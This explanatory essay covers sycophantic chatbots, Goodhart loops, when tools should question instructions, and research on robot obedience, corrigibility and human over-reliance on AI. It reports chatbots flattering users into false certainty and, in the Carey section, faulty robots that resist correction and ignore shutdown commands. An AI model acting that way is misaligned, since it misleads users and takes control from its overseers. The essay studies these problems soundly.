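Chandra and colleagues also modelled a user who knows that the chatbot may be sycophantic but not how often. She estimates this from its replies while learning about the claim. Knowing that the chatbot might be sycophantic greatly reduced false certainty. But when the chatbot could invent facts and 10% to 50% of its replies were sycophantic, false certainty was still significantly more common than with an impartial chatbot. Above 50%, the user noticed the constant agreement and stopped trusting the chatbot. When the chatbot reported only true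 facts, its bias was harder to notice, and it misled these users more often than the chatbot that could invent facts.

These increases are real but small. A user who updates correctly on correct assumptions is wrong in about 1% of the cases where she is 99% sure. So if chatbots vary in sycophancy as the warned user expects, she can become 99% sure of the false claim in at most about 1% of conversations across all the chatbots. Chandra and colleagues reply to such reassurance by quoting OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who wrote that "0.1% of a billion users is still a million people".

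The paper's title therefore needs some qualification. The user who goes badly wrong updates her beliefs ideally, but she starts from a mistaken premise about where her evidence comes from. Chandra and colleagues describe their ideal users as an upper limit on how well humans could resist a sycophantic chatbot. But someone who ignored the chatbot would do better than the unwarned user, because she would stay at 50%.

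### What the result depends on

Chandra and colleagues say that making the user more confident in the truth at the outset lowers the rate of false certainty without changing the general pattern, but the reduction is very large. If every reply is sycophantic and the chatbot can invent facts, a user who starts 50% sure of the false claim becomes certain of it half the time. The rate falls to about 10% for a user who starts 31% sure and to 0.06% for one who starts 12% sure. The user who starts 12% sure rarely states the false belief, so the chatbot usually encourages her to believe the truth.

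The model therefore better explains how someone might go wrong on a question she finds evenly balanced than how she might come to believe something outlandish. It could explain outlandish beliefs if people often talk about ideas they consider unlikely, perhaps because the ideas are exciting or frightening. A chatbot that supported such an idea every time the user mentioned it would eventually persuade her, however sceptical she was at first.

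The model also assumes that each reply contains new evidence and that the user consults no one else. In a real conversation, later replies may largely repeat earlier ones, and a careful user would not count the same evidence twice. Outside information would help, but a little might not be enough. If the simulated user learned one random true fact from elsewhere after every reply, a chatbot that always agreed with her would still push her further from the truth on average once she was more than 60% sure of the falsehood.

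People have spiralled into extreme beliefs during long conversations with chatbots. Chandra and colleagues cite press reports about Eugene Torres, an accountant with no history of mental illness, who came to believe he was trapped in a false universe. On the chatbot's advice, he took more ketamine and cut ties with his family. They also cite the Human Line Project, which had collected almost 300 such cases, and reports linking serious cases to at least 14 deaths. Torres and another user, Allan Brooks, who believed he had made a mathematical discovery, both came to suspect their chatbots were flattering them, but continued to spiral.

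Such cases cannot show how often this happens or what would have happened without the chatbot. Some people may have turned to it because they were already becoming unwell. The simulation isolates the effect of sycophancy but includes no real people. The live-chat experiments by Cheng and colleagues had real people and a controlled comparison, but they measured a single conversation rather than weeks of use.

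### Which loops are Goodhart effects

The patrol loop is an example of causal Goodhart, the variant in which acting on a system breaks the relationship between a proxy and the true goal. Recorded crime is the proxy, and the goal is to divide patrols according to actual crime. Patrols affect how much of that crime gets recorded. The record would have been a good guide if the officer had visited districts at random, but it stops being one when the department uses it to decide where the officer goes.

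Isaac defines Goodhart effects more narrowly than Manheim and Garrabrant do. He argues that every genuine Goodhart effect requires an intervention in how the data arise, which would exclude cases where someone merely selects the highest scores. The patrol loop qualifies under either definition.

In the face experiment, the network enlarged the bias by predicting noisy labels as accurately as it could. Its answers matched the true emotions slightly more often than those of the first group of people. It did not change how that group had judged the faces, so this was not causal Goodhart. Causal Goodhart would begin if developers trained or tested another model on the judgements of people who had learned from this network. Those judgements would partly reflect the network, so agreement between people and the new model would be weaker evidence that either was right.

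The chatbot loop is harder to classify because the answer depends on whose goal we consider. The user wants the truth and treats the replies as evidence, but her own statements influence which evidence she receives. That satisfies both conditions for a self-confirming loop, although she is not trying to maximise anything. A developer who wants to inform users and trains a chatbot on their approval is maximising a proxy. If the chatbot wins approval by strengthening whatever users already believe, it raises the proxy without making them better informed, which is causal Goodhart. Chandra and colleagues build the sycophantic rule into their chatbot, so their simulation shows what such a chatbot could do to a user but not how training produces one.

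## When a tool should question its instructions

A thermostat corrects every departure from its set temperature but doesn't check whether the setting is right. Argyris (1982), in *Organizational Learning and Management Information Systems*, used this limit to distinguish two kinds of learning. In single-loop learning, people correct their actions to meet a given objective. In double-loop learning, they also revise the objective or policy behind those actions, as if the thermostat could check whether its own setting was right. Argyris believed that organisations mostly did single-loop learning and built their information systems, quality controls and audits for it.

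Argyris described a large newspaper whose top managers treated their work together as a contest. Most of them thought a clearer structure and a tighter financial information system would reduce the rivalry. He doubted this but helped them find technical advice. A year later, some errors had disappeared, but the new system hid the more difficult ones, and the managers who had most strongly resisted discussing the rivalry admitted that it was now harder to address.

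Russell Ackoff, a management scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, wrote in *Transforming the Systems Movement* (2004) that "the righter we do the wrong thing, the wronger we become." He gave the example of American prisons, which he said made people more likely to commit a crime than when they went in. If so, a system that imprisoned more people at lower cost would produce more crime.

Ackoff's maxim fits Wiener's bottle factory, where every extra bottle added to the unsaleable stock, but not the firm that hires by an imperfect aptitude test, because a harder search still brings in better employees. Whether to stop work therefore depends not only on whether the premise is flawed, but also on whether doing more of the same work makes things worse.

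Ackoff also observed that accounting systems record things an organisation should not have done but omit things it failed to do. Tool designers face a similar imbalance. Users notice and may complain when a tool queries a sound instruction, but if it silently carries out a flawed one, people may never connect the later loss with the tool's failure to query it.

### The argument for questioning

The argument that a tool should question its instructions depends on four claims, and there is a serious objection to each. The claims are that the premise behind the instructions may be wrong, that the tool can detect the error, that a challenge will lead someone to correct it, and that questioning the instructions does more good than harm.

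Any premise may be wrong, so that possibility alone does little to help a tool decide which ones to question. Users also sometimes work from premises they do not believe. An economist who expects lower growth may rightly enter 7% to show that a pension fund will run short even on an optimistic forecast.

A tool often cannot tell a false premise from a sound one. It may lack information that the user has, and its own model may contain the same mistake. Even the detector that read language models' internal activity in Wagner's tests would raise more false alarms than correct ones if set to catch most false premises.

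Questioning a flawed method does not always get it fixed. Government lawyers and tribunal members both questioned Robodebt's averaging, but the department kept using it. Argyris's general explanation for this kind of failure is that junior staff who fear blame withhold or doctor the information they send to senior managers. The managers respond with tighter control, which makes the staff more fearful.

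Finally, questions take time to answer, and people are more likely to ignore a valid one if the tool has often raised false alarms.

### A rule for deciding

The following rule, which is this reference's own, puts these considerations together. A tool should challenge a premise when

*p* · *d* · *L* > *c* + (1 − *p*) · *f* · *M*.

On the left, *p* is the chance that the premise is wrong, *d* the chance that a challenge fixes it, and *L* the loss avoided by fixing it. On the right, *c* is the loss from asking itself, *f* the chance that a challenge overturns a sound premise, and *M* the loss from overturning it.

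Suppose a premise has a 5% chance of being wrong, a challenge would fix it 60% of the time, and the fix would save £1,000. Asking costs £10, and a challenge to a sound premise has a 2% chance of overturning it, which would cost £500. The expected saving from asking is £30 and the expected cost is £19.50, so the tool should ask. The table changes one number at a time.

| Change | Expected gain | Expected cost | Challenge? |
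|---|---|---|---|
| None | £30 | £19.50 | Yes |
| *L* falls to £100 | £3 | £19.50 | No |
| *p* falls to 3% | £18 | £19.70 | No |
| *d* falls to 30% | £15 | £19.50 | No |
| *f* rises to 10% | £30 | £57.50 | No |

The rule compares averages, so someone who could be ruined by a rare loss might reasonably want the tool to question its instructions sooner. The inputs are also estimates, and fairly small errors in them can change the answer.

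Amplification raises *L*, because a flawed premise does more damage when a tool searches harder with it or applies it to more people. Suppose a mistaken rule costs each person £100, and wrongly dropping a sound rule costs each person £50. For a clerk with one case, asking has an expected gain of £3 and an expected cost of £10.95, made up of £10 for the question and £0.95 for the risk of dropping a sound rule. A program with 1,000 cases can ask once before it starts, still for £10, so its expected gain is £3,000 and its expected cost is £960. Asking becomes worthwhile at five cases.

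In this example, amplification also raises *M*, because wrongly dropping a sound rule affects all 1,000 people. If *f* were 10% instead of 2%, each extra case would add £3 to the expected gain and £4.75 to the expected cost, so a challenge would not be worthwhile at any scale.

*L* and *M* can be equal. The investor with two similar funds lost 0.21 percentage points a year when her optimiser acted on a false estimate. If the estimate had been true and she had ignored it because of a challenge, she would have lost the same amount.

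*M* grows much less when people can still carry out the instruction later. If averaging income had been a sound way to calculate Australian welfare debts, asking employers for payslips first would have delayed the government's money by some months. Because averaging was unsound, skipping that step left hundreds of thousands of people with false debts.

### Inferring what a person wants from their orders

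A tool that applies the rule has to estimate *p*, and a person's past instructions are one source of evidence. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) examines when a robot that uses this evidence does better than one that obeys. The paper uses "robot" to mean any autonomous system.

In their model, a person repeatedly orders a robot to take an action, and the robot can obey or do something else. The value of an action is a weighted sum of its features, and only the person knows the weights. The chance that she orders an action is proportional to exp(value/β), so she usually picks a good one but sometimes makes a mistake, more often when β is larger. The robot estimates the weights from her orders and takes the action that has the highest value under its estimate.

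Milli and colleagues prove that a robot never does worse on average than one that always obeys, provided that its model of the person is right and it averages over all the weights she might have. The two do equally well only if the person always orders the best action. If she makes more errors, the robot can improve more on obedience in the long run, but it learns more slowly because her orders reveal less about what she wants.

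Suppose the owner of a drinks machine always wants tea but presses the coffee button by mistake one morning in five. If the machine follows every order, she gets the right drink on 80% of mornings. If it learns from her orders that she prefers tea and serves it every day, she always gets the right drink.

Another owner presses coffee just as often, but on purpose, because she wants coffee after sleeping badly. The machine that follows orders serves her the right drink every morning, while the machine that always serves tea is right on only 80% of mornings. The two owners' orders may look identical, and the machine cannot detect how either slept.

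Milli and colleagues found the same reversal in simulations with ten possible actions. Robots disobeyed too often when their models lacked features the person cared about, and could do worse than blindly obedient robots. When the models included irrelevant extra features, the robots obeyed more often than they would have with the true model, but still did better than blindly obedient ones. The researchers therefore recommend giving a robot too many features rather than too few.

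The paper also proposes a way to detect missing features. The robot obeys for a trial period, ten orders in the simulation, and checks whether each order would be the best choice under some set of weights in its model. If too many orders fail this test, the robot keeps obeying. This improved results when features were missing and did no harm when they weren't. It would not help the coffee drinker, because a simple liking for coffee explains each of her coffee orders. Milli and colleagues conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but err towards obedience for now.

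### Treating a stated goal as evidence

A designer can also misstate the goal itself. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of Alice, who programs a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She tests it only on dirt and grass. The robot later meets lava, for which she specified no penalty, and if it follows her reward function exactly, it might drive straight through.

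Inverse reward design treats the stated reward as evidence about the true goal. It assumes that designers tend to choose rewards that produce good behaviour in the environment they had in mind. If *w* is a possible set of true weights, its probability given the stated reward is proportional to

exp(β *w* · φ) × P(*w*) / *Z*(*w*).

Here φ lists the average features of the routes, such as how much grass they cross, when the robot optimises the stated reward in the test environment. P(*w*) is the prior probability of the weights, and β measures how good the designer is at choosing rewards. *Z*(*w*) adds up the same exponential for every reward she could have stated, so that a set of weights doesn't become more probable just because it gives every route a high score.

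The test environment contains no lava, so the lava entry in φ is zero whatever reward Alice states. The weight on lava drops out of the calculation, and its probability stays the same as in the prior. Her silence about lava is therefore not evidence that lava is safe.

A robot that is uncertain about the reward for crossing lava may still cross it. Suppose each square of lava could be worth −10, 0 or +10, with equal probability, and crossing one square saves four steps that cost 1 each. The average value of the lava is zero, so a robot that maximises the expected reward takes the short cut, just as a literal one would. A robot that plans for the worst case values the short cut at −10 + 4 = −6 and goes round. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore combined their method with worst-case planning. In simulated grids where 5% of the squares were lava, their robots entered lava less often than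 robots that optimised the stated reward.

The same caution makes the robot avoid a pot of gold, because Alice did not mention gold either. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge this and expect that asking the designer follow-up questions will be the key to fixing such mistakes. They also acknowledge that the method cannot work well if the prior rules out the true goal, and that it does not account for systematic bias in designers' mistakes.

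### When the tool's own assumptions are wrong

Both methods rely on the robot's assumptions about people. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows what can happen when those assumptions are wrong. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), a robot tries to maximise a person's reward while learning from the person what that reward is. An incorrigible system resists correction. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) quotes a definition of a corrigible system as one that cooperates with what its creators regard as a corrective intervention.

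In Carey's first game, a robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth 2 to half of all people and −50 to the other half. In 10% of games, a programming error has reversed a sign, so the robot calculates the risky action's two possible values as 2 and 54. Both exceed the safe action's value, so a faulty robot takes the risky action whatever the person orders. In 5% of games the robot is faulty and the true value is −50, which lowers the average result by 2.5. No result exceeds 2, so the average is negative however well the person gives orders.

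A shutdown command does not help, because the faulty robot calculates that carrying on is worth more than shutting down. Further orders do not help either. The robot learns from them which kind of person it is working for, but its error is in how it values the action for each kind, so it can keep asking for instructions and still ignore the answers.

If programmers instead hard-code the robot to shut down on command, the person can order the safe action and then a shutdown. The working robots earn 1 and the faulty ones earn 0, for an average of 0.9. This protection fails if the robot can take a route on which the person can't give the command. Carey tried to remove the incentive to take that route by changing the rewards. A large reward for shutting down made even the working robots switch themselves off. A reward that left the robot indifferent worked only if avoiding the command carried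 a penalty.

Carey also found a gap in the trial period that Milli and colleagues proposed. Suppose a robot's model treats a good action and a bad one as the same, and the robot always performs the bad one. The robot will predict the person's orders perfectly, pass the test, and then do the wrong thing indefinitely.

*AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) describes a debate about whether a robot's willingness to disobey is a feature (Milli and colleagues) or a bug (Carey). The answer depends on how far people can trust the robot's model. *Human Control* (2023) proves that a CIRL system follows shutdown requests under four conditions, including that the person never requests an unnecessary shutdown and that the system knows everything the person has observed. The drinks machine would not meet the second of these, because it cannot observe its owner's sleep.

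Carey recommends a small override that programmers can verify separately from the rest of the system. The decision rule should not determine whether a tool obeys an order to stop, because a tool with a faulty model will calculate a faulty *p*. Obeying a mistaken order to stop usually causes only a delay. There are exceptions, such as a car in fast traffic, and Milli and colleagues point out that a self-driving car should not let a child switch it to manual by accident.

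### The case for doing as told

A tool that follows its instructions is predictable, so users can learn its limits, test it on known cases and build other systems on it. Suppose a savings spreadsheet silently cut every growth rate by two percentage points because most users are too optimistic. This would help a saver who enters 7% when the true rate is 5%. But a saver who correctly enters 5% would deposit about £41,200 to reach £100,000 in thirty years, when £23,100 would have been enough. Once users discovered the adjustment, some would add two points to compensate. Shrinkage also adjusts people's estimates, but the analyst chooses the prior and can see its effect.

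Users also tend to know more about their own circumstances. Argyris similarly observed that staff close to the work know the details of each case, while senior managers see summaries that leave out whatever is unusual about it. A general-purpose tool is often in the managers' position, with broad information about typical cases but little about the user's.

The user's authority matters most when the premise is a choice rather than a fact. A tool can tell a saver that a 7% return is high by historical standards, but it doesn't have the same standing to tell her that £100,000 is the wrong amount to want. The user's authority is weaker when other people bear the loss. A welfare official may choose how to organise debt recovery, but not whether people legally owe money.

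The weakest of these arguments is that responsibility stays clear when a tool follows its instructions. If a tool changes a premise without telling anyone, people may later be unable to establish who made the decision, but they can't always establish it when the tool does as instructed either. Robodebt's computer applied the rule officials gave it, and it still took a Royal Commission to trace how the rule had come about.

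### Whether people catch the errors

Research on over-reliance gives reasons to doubt one possible defence of obedient tools, that a person will check the result and notice any serious mistake. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect AI predictions, and under-reliance as rejecting correct ones.

Expertise only partly protects people from wrong automated advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists mammograms with suggested ratings that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the accuracy of inexperienced radiologists fell from 79.7% to 19.8%, and that of very experienced ones from 82.3% to 45.5%. The researchers had made up the suggestions, so the results show how people respond to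 supposed AI advice rather than how a particular product performs.

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking — Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, studied what they call cognitive surrender, adopting an AI's answer in place of one's own reasoning. They gave participants reasoning problems and a chatbot they could consult, secretly programmed to be right on some questions and confidently wrong on others. In an experiment with 359 people, participants followed correct advice 92.7% of the time and wrong advice 79.8% of the time, according to Futurism's *Just Giving Up*. Wharton Executive Education (2026) reports that, compared with people working alone, accuracy was 25 percentage points higher with correct advice and 15 points lower with wrong advice.

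Motivation and feedback make people more careful. When Shaw and Nave paid participants for correct answers and immediately told them whether they were right, participants rejected 42% of wrong advice, up from 20%, according to PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*. Payment alone may help less. In another 2026 experiment, which used a model that was usually wrong, people with the AI answered 9% of questions correctly, versus 27% for those without it. Payment raised accuracy with the AI only to 16%, according to The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident*.

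In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) varied the feedback directly. Participants answered difficult questions about subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five of the questions with an assistant. The researchers had told the assistant which answer to argue for.

| Assistant's record so far | Persuaded participants, with feedback | Persuaded participants, without feedback |
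|---|---|---|
| Always right | 67% | 38% |
| Always wrong | 21% | 48% |

Without feedback, participants did not learn to trust the accurate assistant more than the inaccurate one. The researchers had chosen hard questions, and students in a preliminary test got only 47% of them right, so participants had little knowledge to check the advice against. People who use automated tools are often in the same position. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer more to an algorithm as its output becomes harder to verify.

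Feedback on amplified mistakes is often slow or absent. The saver learns only after thirty years that her assumed growth rate was wrong. A police department that sends officers to the places where its records show crime may never learn about the crime missing from those records. People are therefore least likely to catch errors in some of the cases where the tool enlarges them most.

This evidence does not exactly match the claim, because in most of these experiments the tool introduced the mistake, whereas an obedient tool carries out the user's mistake. People seem unlikely to be better at spotting an error they already believe, but these studies did not test that.

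### People over-rely on challenges too

People may also rely too much on tools that question them, and accept a mistaken challenge. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested 46 physicians on questions about skin disease. Each physician answered alone, then saw an AI's answer with cited sources and could change their own.

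With the AI's help, physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers but abandoned 23 right ones. They adopted the correct answer 64.3% of the time when only the AI had it, and gave up the correct answer 35.4% of the time when only they had it.

These two rates are roughly the *d* and *f* of a tool that challenges people by presenting a rival answer with sources. With the other numbers from the first example, the expected gain from a challenge is about £32 and the expected cost £178. The tool should challenge only when the premise has at least a 23% chance of being wrong, compared with about 3% when *f* is 2%. A forceful challenge corrects more mistakes but also overturns more sound premises. Some reasoning models showed the same trade-off between accuracy on true and false claims.

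Evidence that appears to support the AI makes people more willing to change their answers, whether from wrong to right or from right to wrong. In a study by Chanda and colleagues, when the AI was wrong, physicians kept their own correct answer in only 8 of 23 cases if they judged that at least one source supported the AI's answer, compared with 23 of 25 if they judged that none did. The researchers did not assign the supportive sources at random, so harder questions may explain part of the gap.

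A richer interface may not make people better at telling correct advice from wrong advice either. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an AI gave correct advice 75% of the time. Participants with a richer interface followed 77.4% of the correct advice, compared with 67.8% without it, but they overrode only 35.4% of the wrong advice, compared with 43.8%. On these figures, they made the right decision 67% of the time with the richer interface and 62% without it, both below the 75% they would have reached by always following the AI.

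### Between obedience and refusal

A tool does not have to choose between silent obedience and refusal. The table shows four other responses to the saver who enters 7%.

| Response | What the tool does | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Ask | Asks where the 7% comes from before calculating | It takes time, and she may not know |
| State the assumption | Gives a deposit of £13,100 and notes that this requires 7% growth every year | She may overlook the note |
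| Show how the result changes | Gives £13,100 for 7% and £23,100 for 5% | Someone has to choose what to vary |
| Limit the scale | Calculates her plan, but does not apply 7% to other customers until someone checks it | It delays everyone if 7% is right |

Asking works best when the user has information that the tool lacks. A drinks machine that asked "Coffee today?" would serve both of its owners correctly. Asking works less well when the user is mistaken, because a saver who believes she will earn 7% will confirm that figure. Asking where she got it is more useful than asking whether she is sure, since an answer such as "last year's return" shows that she is relying on a single year.

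Stating the assumption takes almost none of the user's time and leaves the decision with her. The evidence that it helps is mixed. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that studies of explanations have produced conflicting results, but cites several in which telling people about a model's uncertainty helped them recognise unreliable advice or rely on it less. In a randomised study that *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises, biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the effect. People also overlook indirect corrections in long answers, so a tool should probably put the assumption next to the result and state plainly what depends on it.

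Showing how the result changes with the premise has an advantage over the other responses, because it doesn't require the tool to detect whether the premise is wrong. A saver who sees £13,100 next to £23,100 learns that the growth rate is worth checking, and an economist who chose 7% deliberately can keep it. The method becomes unwieldy with many premises. A portfolio optimiser with twenty inputs, each with a high and a low value, has more than a million combinations. Varying one input at a time takes only forty runs but misses cases where two moderate errors combine to cause serious damage.

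Some tools withhold an answer when they are uncertain, which is closer to refusing an instruction than questioning it. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) found that this reduced the harm from over-reliance overall but led people to miss more real cases (false negatives). A withheld answer can also mislead people if they take it to mean that there is nothing to find.

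Limiting the scale suits systems that apply one rule to many people. If a rule would cost each person £100 and a million people are waiting, stopping after the first 1,000 caps the loss at £100,000 instead of £100 million. If the rule is sound, the pause only delays it. During the pause, someone needs to check a sample of cases against independent evidence. If the rule is wrong in one case in ten, a random sample of 50 has a 99.5% chance of containing an error. If it is wrong in one case in a thousand, the chance is only 5%, and raising it to 95% would take a sample of about 3,000.

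Robodebt shows that a pause also needs somebody with the power to act on the result. Before the launch, the department's own comparison had shown that averaging was unreliable, but the scheme went ahead. A limit on scale would have protected people only if the system could not send the next batch of letters until someone outside the savings programme had approved the check.
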